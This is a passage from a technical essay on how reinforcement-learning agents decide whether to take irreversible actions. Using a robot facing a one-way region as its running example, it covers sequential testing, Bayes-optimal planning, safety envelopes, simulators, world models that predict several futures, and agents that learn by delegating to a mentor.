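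Even one reading is valuable. At p = 0.6, a "good" reading raises the probability to 78 percent and a "bad" one lowers it to 39 percent. If the robot enters only after a "good" reading, its expected gain per step is 0.578 instead of 0.52. Over 10,000 steps, this adds about 580 units of reward, while taking the reading subtracts only 0.5.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s when to stop. His sequential probability ratio test fixes two limits in advance, and the observer keeps reading until the evidence reaches one of them. It measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds, so that successive readings add. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each reading moves the total up or down by ln(7/3) = 0.847 nats. If the region is good, 70 percent of the moves are up and 30 percent are down, so evidence accrues at

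(0.7 − 0.3) × 0.847 = 0.339 nats per reading.

An error rate of about 1 in 10,000 requires ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats. The robot therefore needs an average of 9.21/0.339 ≈ 27 readings, which carry a total penalty of about 14 units. In practice it stops when either side leads by 11, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 11,000. Some tests take 15 readings and others take 40.

Stopping at a fixed lead is the best possible way to use the signal. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, consider a coin known to favour either heads or tails, by the same amount in either case, which is mathematically the same problem. They show that any other stopping rule can be changed step by step into one that stops at a fixed lead, with no step making it worse. A robot that decided on the number of readings in advance would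 need about 80 for the same error rate, because it would keep reading after the answer was clear.

The right error rate depends on how much the agent loses by taking each reading and by answering wrongly. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* explains how these two losses determine the limits. The robot loses about 0.4T if it wrongly enters and about 0.3T if it wrongly stays out. If it sets the error rate near 1/T, it loses at most about 0.4 units to mistakes on average, however long the run. Nearly all of the loss then comes from the readings. In the bad case, the robot loses 0.5 per reading. In the good case, each reading also delays its entry, so it loses 0.8 per reading compared with entering at once.

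| Steps left | Average readings | Loss in the bad case | Loss in the good case | Best guarantee without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 171 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 14 | 22 | 1,700 |
| 1 million | 41 | 20 | 33 | 171,000 |
| 1 billion | 61 | 31 | 49 | 171 million |

Every tenfold increase in the horizon adds about seven readings. With such a signal, the loss grows with the logarithm of the horizon, even though the robot gets only one chance to enter.

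No algorithm can do much better with the same signal. Balsubramani (2026) explains in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* that any sequential test with error rate α needs about ln(1/α)/D observations, where D is the divergence, or the average evidence per observation. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) obtains a matching upper bound, with one extra observation, for an agent that tests which actions are unsafe. That agent learns by taking the actions, which the robot can't safely do.

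The same logarithm appears in ordinary problems where the agent chooses to commit. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, study a company that tries two versions of a website and then keeps one for the rest of the month. If the company knows the size of the difference between them, Wald's test gives a quarter of the regret of a fixed-length trial. If the company can keep switching, its regret can be half that of the best strategy that has to commit. The robot can't keep switching, because the passage forces it to commit.

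The robot could reverse its decision to stay home, but it has no reason to. If another reading wasn't worth 0.5 when it stopped, it won't be worth 0.5 later, when the robot has the same belief and fewer steps left.

If a robot maximizes only its gain, or long-run average reward, no stopping rule is best. Taking any finite number of readings does not lower this average, so one more is always worthwhile, and every stopping rule can be slightly improved by waiting for stronger evidence. But a robot that keeps reading forever never enters. It needs a finite horizon or a discount factor to determine when to stop reading.

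The number of readings the robot needs depends heavily on how accurate they are. To reach an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about five readings if each is right 90 percent of the time, about 114 if each is right 60 percent of the time, and about 11,500 at 51 percent, which is more than it could take in a run of 10,000 steps.

The assumption that readings are independent matters even more. Suppose one sensor in a hundred responds to something other than the region, and reads "good" 70 percent of the time whether the region is good or bad. The robot can't detect this from the readings. If the region is bad, the robot now has a 1 percent chance of being misled, no matter how many readings it takes, and the resulting loss over a million steps averages about 4,000 units. The loss again grows in proportion to time, though much more slowly than without a signal.

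### Bayes-optimality

The break-even belief, the option value and the sequential test are all special cases of treating the agent's belief as part of its state. This produces a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Arumugam and Singh (2022) describe in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. An action then changes both the agent's situation and what it believes, and the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward accounting for both effects.

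Let W(n, p) be the most reward the robot can expect with n steps left and belief p. If it has enough time to reach the region, then to a close approximation

W(n, p) = max { 0.5n, (0.1 + 0.7p)(n − 10), E[W(n − 1, p′)] }.

The first term is the value of staying home for good, the second is the value of entering now, and the third is the value of taking one more reading, after which the belief becomes p′. The robot can fill in a table of these values by working backward from the end of the run. It doesn't need a separate bonus for keeping options open or a penalty for irreversible actions, because the equation already includes the value of taking another reading, an option the robot loses when it enters.

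The answer depends on the prior, the belief the robot starts with, and depends on it entirely when there is no signal. When a good signal exists, the prior has only a mild effect. A robot that starts at p = 0.06 instead of p = 0.6 needs about nine more readings to reach the same confidence in a good region.

An extreme prior can also stop the robot from looking. If it has 10,000 steps left and gives the good case a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a good region is worth about 0.3 units, less than it gives up to take one reading, so it never looks. If the region is good, the robot loses 0.3 units per step for the whole run, yet it is still Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter's AIXI makes the opposite error and enters hell because of an unlucky prior. A Bayes-optimal agent acts well given its beliefs, so Bayes-optimality offers little protection when those beliefs are poor.

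The Bayes-optimal policy can also be hard to compute. The robot has only two hypotheses, and its belief depends on a single number, the lead, but with many hypotheses the table of possible beliefs becomes enormous. In reversible environments, posterior sampling is a practical substitute that comes close to Bayes-optimal in the long run. It fails in environments with harmful traps because the agent eventually enters them.

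Kosoy reports that, in general, no other efficient algorithm can take its place. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even when every possible environment is deterministic and the agent has a complete list of them. With m possible environments, it is also NP-hard to guarantee an approximation whose error is much smaller than 1/m.

An example with n junctions in a row shows where the difficulty comes from. At each junction the agent turns left or right. Each of m equally likely environments has its own short list of lucky turns, such as "left at the second junction, right at the fifth or right at the ninth". The first lucky turn takes the agent to a region where the reward is always 1. Any other turn takes it to the next junction or, from the last junction, to a region where the reward is always 0.

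While the agent is walking, it knows only that none of its turns so far was lucky. It can therefore choose all n turns in advance, and its expected reward is the fraction of the m lists that contain at least one of them. Deciding whether some plan includes a turn from every list is a standard NP-hard problem, like the one Moldovan and Abbeel built into the way home. If no plan does, the best one earns at most 1 − 1/m, so an algorithm that was always accurate to within less than 1/m could also solve this problem.

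The worst-case result doesn't rule out good methods for environments with more structure. Arumugam and Singh define a measure of how complex a planning problem is, aiming to find easier ones. Kosoy suggests a rule of thumb: be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss, and pessimistic when resolving it would mean a large loss. Under this rule, the robot would explore freely around its home but assume the worst about the region until it had evidence.

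### Does an average mean anything to an agent that enters once?

At p = 0.6, entering has an expected gain of 0.52 per step. This is an average over many runs, but the robot has only one run, in which it permanently earns either 0.8 or 0.1 per step.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more generally. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average over time within a single long run. One-way regions usually break this equality, because the average within a run depends on where the agent ends up.

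In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns about 89 points per trip and the long route about 80, but each trip on the short route carries a 1 percent chance that somebody destroys the robot. Over many trips, a robot that always takes the short route is almost certain to be destroyed.

This is a good argument against judging a policy by one trip, but it doesn't count against expected value, because the expected total over the whole run already accounts for the deliveries a destroyed robot can't make. When the routes are compared over the same number of trips, the long route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

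In a harder example, an agent starts with 100 units of wealth and repeatedly stakes a fraction of it on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake and tails takes away 40 percent. Staking everything increases expected wealth by 5 percent per round, to about 13,000 units after a hundred rounds. But a run with fifty heads and fifty tails ends with about half a unit. A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all the expected wealth, and the gap between expected and typical wealth grows as the agent looks further ahead. When Baumann and colleagues trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on this game, its policies also lost money.

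For such cases, *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes an objective that combines expected reward with the growth rate of a single long run. If only the growth rate counts, the agent should stake a quarter of its wealth each time, and in a typical run its wealth grows by about 0.6 percent per round.

The robot's problem is different because its rewards add instead of multiplying, and because it enters only once. Repeated coin tosses average out within a run, so nearly every long run has the same growth rate. Nothing averages out in the region, where the robot can learn only which case it was in. Before it enters, it still needs some way to weigh a possible 0.8 against a possible 0.1. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that average-reward methods share this limitation, since they also take an expectation. They advise an agent that might start in either of two separate environments to learn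 the policy that suits the actual one, but the robot can do this only if it gets a signal about which case it faces before it enters.

If it has to decide without one, the bar depends on how the designer weighs the two outcomes.

| What the designer maximizes | Enter if p is above |
|---|---|
| Expected reward per step | 57% |
| Expected logarithm of reward per step | 77% |
| The most likely reward per step | 50% |
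| The worst possible reward per step | never, unless the region is certainly good |

Focusing on the typical run makes the gambler more careful but the robot less careful. At p = 0.55, the most likely result of entering is 0.8, although the expected gain is only 0.485. So an objection to expected value doesn't always support caution.

Maximizing expected reward is easiest to defend when there are many robots. If a designer sends 1,000 robots into separate regions, each good with probability 0.6, the fleet will average close to 0.52 and has about a 97 percent chance of earning more than it would have at home. If all 1,000 enter the same region, they succeed or fail together, so their chance of earning more than at home is 60 percent, the same as for a single robot. A designer who would find that failure disproportionately bad can have the robots maximize the expected value of a measure such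 as the logarithm of reward.

The choice of measure matters less as evidence accumulates. Once the robot's probability reaches 99.99 percent, it is far above every bar in the table except the worst-case one. An agent also needs more evidence at each boundary if it will cross many of them. With a 1 percent error rate at each, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred boundaries without a mistake. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99 percent. Reaching that lower error rate with the signal that is right 70 percent of the time takes about 27 readings per boundary instead of 14.

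## How can an agent gather evidence without entering?

The rules for when to stop reading assume that the robot can read a signal from home. In environments without such a signal, the robot needs either data from elsewhere or an experiment it can run on its own side of the boundary, with a result that depends on what is on the other side.

### When can an agent learn safely?

Kosoy states the requirement as a property of the prior, the agent's initial beliefs. The Bayesian regret is the value per step the agent could expect if it knew which environment it was in, minus the value per step of the best policy it can follow without knowing. The prior is learnable if this regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

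With p = 0.6 and no signal, the robot's difference is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16 per step no matter how far ahead it looks, so its prior is unlearnable. With the signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, the difference falls to about 0.002 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.00003 over a million. The passage is still irreversible, but the robot can now do all its learning at home. Kosoy says that people often use this kind of strategy.

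The result depends on how the designer divides the agent's beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose the robot has no signal, and the designer models the region's quality as a coin toss that happens when the robot enters. Only one environment is then possible, so the robot has nothing to learn and its regret is zero. It still enters at p = 0.6 and still expects 0.52 per step. Vanishing regret therefore shows only that the agent learns whatever the designer treated as unknown rather than as chance.

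Checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard. The row of junctions from the previous section shows why. Each possible environment there has its own list of lucky turns, and the prior is learnable exactly when some plan includes a turn from every list. Kosoy therefore looked for a narrower condition that a computer can check quickly.

### The expanding safety envelope

She calls her proposal the expanding safety envelope. Each possible environment comes with a list of safe actions. An action may be on the list only if it preserves the best long-run value, as the trap-avoiding actions defined earlier do. For every state, the list must also include an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The agent then proceeds in rounds:

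1. It finds the actions that are on the safe list of every environment it still considers possible.
2. It chooses among these at random until it knows where they lead and how often. If it reaches a state with no such action, the procedure fails.
3. It rules out every environment that doesn't match what it saw.
4. It starts again with the remaining environments, whose lists may have more actions in common.

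A three-state version of the robot's world shows this. At home, the robot can stay for a reward of 0.5, climb to a lookout, or enter the region, which has no exit and gives 0.8 per step if it is good or 0.1 if it is bad. The lookout gives no reward, and the robot can only hold on there. The wind blows it back home with probability 0.3 per step if the region is good and 0.7 if it is bad.

| State | Action | Safe in the good case? | Safe in the bad case? |
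|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | Yes | Yes |
| Home | Climb to the lookout | Yes | Yes |
| Home | Enter the region | Yes | No |
| Lookout | Hold on | Yes | Yes |
| Region | Remain | Yes | Yes |

In the first round, the robot doesn't enter, because entering is missing from one of the lists. It moves between home and the lookout and counts how often the wind blows it down. If the frequency settles near 30 percent, the robot rules out the bad case. In the second round, only the good list remains, and it includes entering, so the robot can go in. If the frequency settles near 70 percent, only the bad list remains, and the robot stays home permanently.

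SafeMDP and the other methods that require a way back would keep the robot out in both cases. Kosoy's procedure can certify a one-way door as safe because it defines a safe action as one that preserves long-run value, whether or not the agent can return.

The procedure doesn't always succeed. If the wind were the same in both cases, the robot would learn nothing from the first round and would never certify the door. In Heaven or Hell, no action is on both lists, so the procedure fails immediately.

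A designer can find out in advance which of these will happen, in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and hypotheses. An agent that chooses at random among certified actions eventually settles in a set of states that it can't leave using those actions. These sets don't overlap, so there are at most as many of them as there are states, which limits the number of outcomes the check must follow.

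Kosoy's description assumes that the agent learns the transition probabilities exactly. In a finite run it would have to accept some error rate, as in the sequential test. A more serious weakness is that any hypothesis, however improbable, can rule out an action. Suppose the designer adds a one-in-a-million possibility that the ladder to the lookout collapses and leaves the robot stuck without reward. Climbing is no longer on every list, so the robot never climbs. In a run of 10,000 steps, that possibility lowers the expected reward from climbing by less than 0.01 units, while the view from the lookout is worth hundreds.

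The obvious remedy is to drop some hypotheses. Kosoy asks whether an algorithm could find the set of hypotheses with the highest total probability for which the procedure works. This may be much harder than checking one given set. Similarly, a system of linear equations is easy to solve when all of them can hold at once, but when they conflict, it is hard to find the largest number that can hold together. Kosoy speculated that her question is related to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to such problems. If so, an algorithm might find a nearly best set but not the best one. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The proof doesn't address Kosoy's question, whose link to the conjecture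 is still speculation.

An agent that drops a true hypothesis may fall into a trap. Kosoy wants such an agent to at least notice its mistake and avoid the next trap. She leaves open what regret bounds the procedure could achieve.

### Evidence from somebody else's steps

The lookout works because the consequences of the robot's own actions depend on the region. Sometimes an agent can also observe steps it doesn't take. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) models this with a graph of state-action pairs. An edge from one pair to another means that taking the first action also shows the agent a reward and a next state for the second. The paper's example is a robot whose sensors cover the positions in its line of sight. If our robot had a window onto the region, an edge would run from staying at home to an action inside, so each step on the home loop would also give it a sample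 of the region's reward.

If the robot has no window, it may be able to ask for evidence. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner can specify a policy and request a roll-out, a trial run that an outside source carries out and reports. Plaut and colleagues study a different kind of help, in which a mentor shows the agent what to do in its current situation. A roll-out shows what would happen under the learner's chosen policy, and the learner has to draw its own conclusions.

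The algorithm requests roll-outs only when necessary. Maillard and colleagues proved that its regret after T steps grows no faster than √T, while the roll-outs it requests contain only on the order of log T transitions in total. The result covers a large class of multichain MDPs, but not all.

In the running example, a single roll-out of eleven transitions would be enough, because it ends with the first reward inside the region. In a more random environment, the learner would need repeated roll-outs to reduce its error rate to about 1/T. The number of roll-outs would probably grow with the logarithm of the horizon, since the number of readings in the sequential test did too.

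In illustrative grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard optimistic learners. These are easy to beat in environments with harmful traps, because optimistic learners tend to enter the traps, and neither R-Max nor UCRL can request anything.

If another physical robot carries out the roll-out, that robot ends up in the region and can't come back. This may still be worthwhile for a fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots face the same region at p = 0.6, and one goes in first and can send a message out. The scout's expected reward is 0.52 per step, while that of each of the other 999 is 0.68, ignoring a short wait. A single robot has no scout to send, so it would need to run the trial in a simulator.

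### What a simulator provides

In theoretical work, a simulator, or generative model, is a program that takes any state and action and returns a random next state with the correct probabilities. The agent doesn't have to be in that state, so it can sample actions inside the region and learn from the results without entering.

The number of samples the agent needs still depends on the one-way structure. Zurek and Chen (2024) show this in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* with a three-state environment. In the first state, one action leads to a second state, where the reward is 0.5 forever. The other action gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent in the first state, but with probability 1/T it leads to a third state, where the reward is 0 forever. Repeating this second action therefore earns 1 per step for about T steps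 and then nothing.

Suppose T is 1,000. If the agent samples the tempting action 500 times, there is a 61 percent chance that it never sees the fall. The action then appears to give a reward of 1 forever, so the agent will choose it. The agent needs about 4,600 samples to reduce the chance of missing the fall to 1 percent. Discounting can also make the agent give the danger too little weight. Even with a perfect model, it prefers the tempting action unless γ is above about 0.999.

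Zurek and Chen capture this difficulty with a transient-time parameter B. Under a fixed policy, the process passes through transient states and eventually settles among recurrent states, to which it keeps returning. B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the process first reaches a recurrent state, for every fixed policy and every starting state. B is T in the three-state environment and 10 in the robot's world, because a robot that leaves home reaches the region after ten steps.

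A second parameter, H, is the difference between the highest and lowest relative values h under an optimal policy. In the robot's good case it is 8, the reward the robot gives up on the way in. With S states and A actions, the total number of samples that suffices to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every state is about

S · A · (B + H)/ε²,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. For the robot, with 13 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 47,000 simulated steps. The figure doesn't depend on how long the robot will run afterwards. Zurek and Chen also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case. In the three-state environment H is zero, which shows that H alone can't determine how many samples an agent needs when some regions are one-way.

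Their algorithm is simple. It samples every action in every state equally often, builds an estimated MDP from the results, and finds the best discounted policy in it. The essential choice is the discount factor,

γ = 1 − ε/(12(B + H)),

which is about 0.9995 for the robot. This makes the agent look far enough ahead to see which region it will end up in. The designer must know an upper bound on B + H beforehand, and this can be hard to get. Zurek and Chen constructed pairs of environments in which H is 1 in one and as large as desired in the other, but which a given number of samples can't reliably tell apart.

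Later work has removed some of these limitations, mostly in environments without harmful traps. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) achieves the best rate without prior knowledge of H, but leaves multichain environments to future work. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) determines the required number of samples up to constant factors, in terms of either H or the diameter. Neither version helps the robot, because in its world H alone is not enough and the diameter is infinite. The constants also matter in practice, since one factor in Zurek and Chen's bound for discounted problems is 37², or 1,369.

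For multichain environments, Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, sped up planning by treating the choice of region as a navigation problem, separate from the problem of behaving well inside each region. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, extended the B + H bound to agents that must also keep a second long-run average, such as a measure of safety, above a limit. If the agent may miss the limit by ε, the number of samples grows at the same rate as before. If it must meet the limit exactly, the bound increases by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which some policy can meet the limit, so a margin of 0.1 makes the bound a hundred times larger.

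Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, use a simulator to improve a policy directly, without first estimating an MDP. Their guarantee compares the result only with policies that give every action some positive probability. A robot that leaves home with probability one in a million at each step will eventually leave, so in the bad case every policy in the comparison has a gain of 0.1. A policy that never leaves has a gain of 0.5, but the comparison excludes it. Lee and Ryu note that the gain can jump in this way when a probability reaches zero.

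An agent without a simulator may have to learn from recordings. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) shows that the recordings must cover the transient states as well as the states where a good policy settles. Recordings from robots already in the region would show its reward of 0.8 per step, but not which door leads there.

### Why the average prediction is not enough

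For a physical robot, the simulator is often a learned model. A latent world model is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how the embedding will change after an action. Designers usually train such networks to minimize squared error, and the prediction that minimizes it is the average of the possible outcomes.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a patch of thin ice. The direct route to a goal crosses the ice and takes 10 time units. Half the time, the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at 50. Crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units on average, so a 20-unit detour is better. But the network predicts a point between "across" and "fallen". This prediction matches neither outcome and does not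 include a fall.

A robot that maximizes expected reward can safely replace a region's uncertain reward with its mean. The network, however, averages the states, and the value of an average state can be very different from the average value of the states. For example, if the robot could end up on the far bank or in the water, the average is a position halfway between them, which may look like a good place to continue from.

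Chowdhury and colleagues proved that no planner can avoid this problem if the average prediction is all it knows about how the environment behaves. Let L be the length of the episode, T the time the crossing takes, and p the probability of falling. There are two environments with identical average predictions, one without a fall and one with it, such that the planner's expected losses of time in the two add up to at least

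p(L − T)/2, rounded down.

The proof resembles the argument for Heaven or Hell. In one environment, crossing always leads to a state whose embedding is the average of "across" and "fallen", and the agent can still reach the goal from there. In the other, crossing leads to "across" or "fallen" by chance. The planner receives the same inputs in both, so it crosses with the same probability. With the numbers above, the detour wastes 10 units in the first environment and crossing wastes 10 in the second, so the two losses add up to at least 10 whatever that probability is. More computing time doesn't help, because the prediction doesn't contain the information needed to tell the environments apart.

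Their planner, CoLaP, keeps the learned model but adds a second network that generates several possible futures for each plan. A third network estimates the time from each future to the goal. This estimate must depend on the direction of travel. Falling through the ice takes one unit of time, so a symmetric estimate would put the fallen agent only one unit from where it stood before. The network learns the difference from recordings without failure labels. The recordings show agents falling but never climbing out, so training keeps the estimated time to fall in short and pushes the estimated time to get out up to a maximum.

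CoLaP was tested on nine simulated tasks, seven of them with irreversible hazards such as ice, a pit or a patch that breaks a robot arm. It reached the goal in 66.8 percent of episodes on average, compared with 45.4 percent for the standard planner using the same learned model. In one ice task, CoLaP succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes with eight sampled futures, while a planner that used the same time estimate but only one predicted future succeeded in 77.5 percent.

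Chowdhury and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on four tasks that the planner could solve almost perfectly with the hazard switched off. The full method succeeded in 91.4 percent of episodes. Success fell to 70.1 percent without the sampled futures and to 63.4 percent without the time estimate. In a separate comparison, making the time estimate symmetric reduced success from 88.9 to 61.1 percent. They also tested the planner with one future on a slightly different set of four tasks, giving it more than twenty times as many candidate plans to search. Its average success rose only from 59.6 to 61.8 percent, as the theorem would suggest, while CoLaP reached 81.4 percent.

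CoLaP can also plan to look before acting. In another example, two doors lead to the goal and one is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 time units on average, while checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 units and brings the total down to 12. A planner that commits to one sequence of actions gains nothing from visiting the switch, because its later actions can't depend on what the switch shows. CoLaP lets a plan branch after an observation. With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, branching raised success on this task from 59 to 87 percent and raised the share of episodes in which the agent visited the switch from zero to 73.5 percent.

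Looking helps only if the information arrives while the agent can still change its plan. On the four hazard tasks, branching added only 1 to 4 percentage points, because the agent got no warning before a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that branching doesn't help if, when the agent could change its plan, it has either already fallen or is in the same situation as in every other future where it hasn't fallen. The robot's first reward inside the region also comes too late.

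### When the simulator is wrong

All these guarantees assume the samples follow the real environment's probabilities. If they don't, more sampling only makes the agent more certain of a wrong answer.

In a communicating environment, a small error usually has a small effect, roughly the size of the error multiplied by the time the agent needs to recover. One-way regions remove this protection. Suppose the simulator for Zurek and Chen's three-state environment leaves out the fall, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent then expects a gain of 1 from the tempting action but gets 0, when it could have had 0.5.

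Errors in a learned model also build up along a path. If the model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts the end of a ten-step path correctly about 90 percent of the time, and the end of a hundred-step path about 37 percent of the time.

The agent's search makes the simulator's errors more harmful, because it looks for whatever the simulator rates most highly. Suppose there are ten one-way regions, all bad, and the simulator has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking each for a good one. The chance that at least one looks good is then about 40 percent, and the agent will enter a region that does.

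Some errors in a simulator are harmless because they don't change the decision. If a robot must choose now and should enter a region only when the probability that it is good is at least 57 percent, it will enter whether the simulator gives the correct 70 percent or a mistaken 80. Chowdhury and colleagues trained CoLaP on data in which a typical crossing failed half the time, then tested it where 75 percent failed. It still succeeded 93.5 percent of the time on the ice task and 87.5 percent on a robot arm task, because avoiding the hazard was right at either probability.

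CoLaP did badly when its model left out something important. In a task where a robot arm carries a cube past a hole, it succeeded in 0.5 percent of episodes. The arm filled most of the image, and the embedding hardly changed when the cube moved. A planner that predicted a single future failed in every episode even with the hole switched off, so better reasoning about irreversible outcomes could not have helped.

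A learned model also needs data about what happens after entry. In one of the arm tasks, the arm broke in 21.6 percent of the 15,000 recorded episodes, or more than 3,000 times. Chowdhury and colleagues also used the simulator's record of positions to give risky moments extra weight in training. Broken arms are harmless in simulation, but on real machines thousands of them would have to break for the agent to learn to avoid entry this way.

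If nobody has been inside the region, the simulator's predictions about it are extrapolations, and the robot should treat them together as a single piece of evidence. Suppose such simulators are right about such regions 90 percent of the time. If the robot starts from even odds, a favourable result raises its probability that the region is good to 90 percent, and a million more simulated entries leave it there. This is about as much evidence as being two or three "good" readings ahead with the 70 percent signal. That is enough for a robot that has to decide at once, but a robot that can still take real readings from home should keep taking them.

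The robot can also test the simulator against what it observes at home. This helps to the extent that the simulator's errors at home and inside the region have a common cause. The robot may notice on its own loop that the simulator gets the friction of the ground wrong, but a simulator that leaves out a hazard found only inside the region can still pass every test the robot can run.

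## When can a mentor's guidance replace trial and error?

A mentor may know about a hazard that is missing from the simulator. If the robot asks for help at home and the mentor leads it into the passage, the robot learns something about the region without guessing, though how much depends on what the mentor knows.

Researchers have proved guarantees for three kinds of agents that can ask a mentor for guidance. The guarantees differ in what the mentor must know and in whether they compare the agent with the best possible policy or only with the mentor.

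### A mentor who avoids traps and is sometimes right

In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy proposed, the agent has one extra action, delegating, which lets the mentor act for that step. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees what the mentor chose and where it led.

The mentor has to be "ε-sane" for some ε between 0 and 1. This means that in every state, the mentor

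- takes only actions that preserve the best long-run value, and
- takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

"Optimal" here means optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so waiting at home is not optimal if the region is good. A sane mentor for the robot therefore sometimes enters if the region is good and never enters if it is bad. The mentor may make any number of reversible mistakes. Sanity is a much weaker requirement than the one in Kosoy's earlier work, where the optimal action had to be the mentor's most likely choice.

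The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying where every action leads and how the mentor behaves. It already knows the reward in every state. To fit the robot's problem into this form, a designer would describe the good and bad cases as two possible destinations of the same passage.

The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
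2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step, using the mentor's choice as evidence if it delegated.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check until the next draw. If no action passes, it delegates to the mentor.

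The main problem with posterior sampling is that the robot enters the region as soon as it samples the hypothesis that the region is good. The check in Kosoy's algorithm fixes this by making the robot delegate to the mentor instead. If the region is bad, the mentor stays at home, and the robot learns from that.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds and delegates at every step, and the mentor enters good regions with probability 0.1 per step. If the region is good, the mentor takes the robot in after ten delegations on average, and the robot has nothing left to decide. If the region is bad, the mentor stays at home every time, and each stay multiplies the robot's odds that the region is good by 0.9. After 88 stays, the robot assigns a probability below 1 in 10,000 to the region being good. It has lost no reward, because staying at home was the right choice.

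A similar argument limits the number of delegations in general. The agent typically delegates because two hypotheses disagree about the mentor. Under one, the mentor takes the proposed action with a probability above ε, and under the other, the mentor never takes it. Each hypothesis has a probability of at least η, or the agent would have dropped it. Watching the mentor therefore provides, on average, an amount of information on the order of ηε. If the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, it has only ln N nats of uncertainty to remove, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of

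ln N/(ηε).

The threshold η lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, one far-fetched hypothesis could block an action for a very long time, as in the expanding safety envelope. But it also means the agent may drop the true hypothesis. For a horizon of about T steps (γ = 1 − 1/T), Kosoy sets η proportional to T^(−1/4). Total regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as T^(1/4).

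For a million steps, these figures are about 32,000 units of regret and 32 delegations, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, since both bounds include N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. The agent also has to compute its updated beliefs exactly, which Plaut and colleagues note is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses.

Much of the regret can come from discarding the true hypothesis. At a million steps, the threshold η is about 3 percent if the constant is 1, so the robot would give up on the good region after the mentor stays out 33 times in a row. A mentor who enters with probability 0.1 does this about 3 percent of the time, and the robot then loses 0.3 per step for the rest of the run. The expected loss is about 9,000 units. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 reduces it to about 30 units, so a designer who knew that the robot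 had only this one decision to make should choose a lower threshold.

### Why the agent can do better than its mentor

Kosoy's bound compares the agent with the best possible policy, even though the mentor may be far from optimal. Suppose an agent can choose among ten jobs at every step, one of which pays 1 while the others pay 0. A mentor who picks jobs at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, because no job is a trap. The mentor earns an average of 0.1 per step, as would an agent that always delegated. Kosoy's agent relies on the mentor to learn which actions are safe but works out for itself which of them are best, so it ends up earning close to 1 per step.

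One of the proofs of Kosoy's result discards every state that the agent can't reach from its start, but it doesn't require a way back from the states that remain. The robot can reach the region from home, so the region stays in the model. In a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post, Michael Cohen doubted whether the result covers one-way regions, because he took this step to mean that the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

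### Deferring when there is something to learn

Kosoy's agent needs finite sets of hypotheses and states, but Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for a much wider class of environments, including every computable one. Mentee has separate beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. The theorems don't require the mentor to have any minimum level of skill.

Mentee decides at random whether to defer to the mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Let V(m, k) be the amount that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to learn from following the mentor for m steps. It measures this by how far the experience would shift its two beliefs. The probability of deferring is

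β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, c · V(m, k)/m}, summed over all m ≥ 1 and all k from 0 to m − 1,

where c is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β is a valid probability.

The sum includes long periods with the mentor and past values of V because some facts can be learned only over several steps in a row. If Mentee expects to learn a lot from ten steps with the mentor, β stays higher for all ten steps, so the mentor has some chance of completing them.

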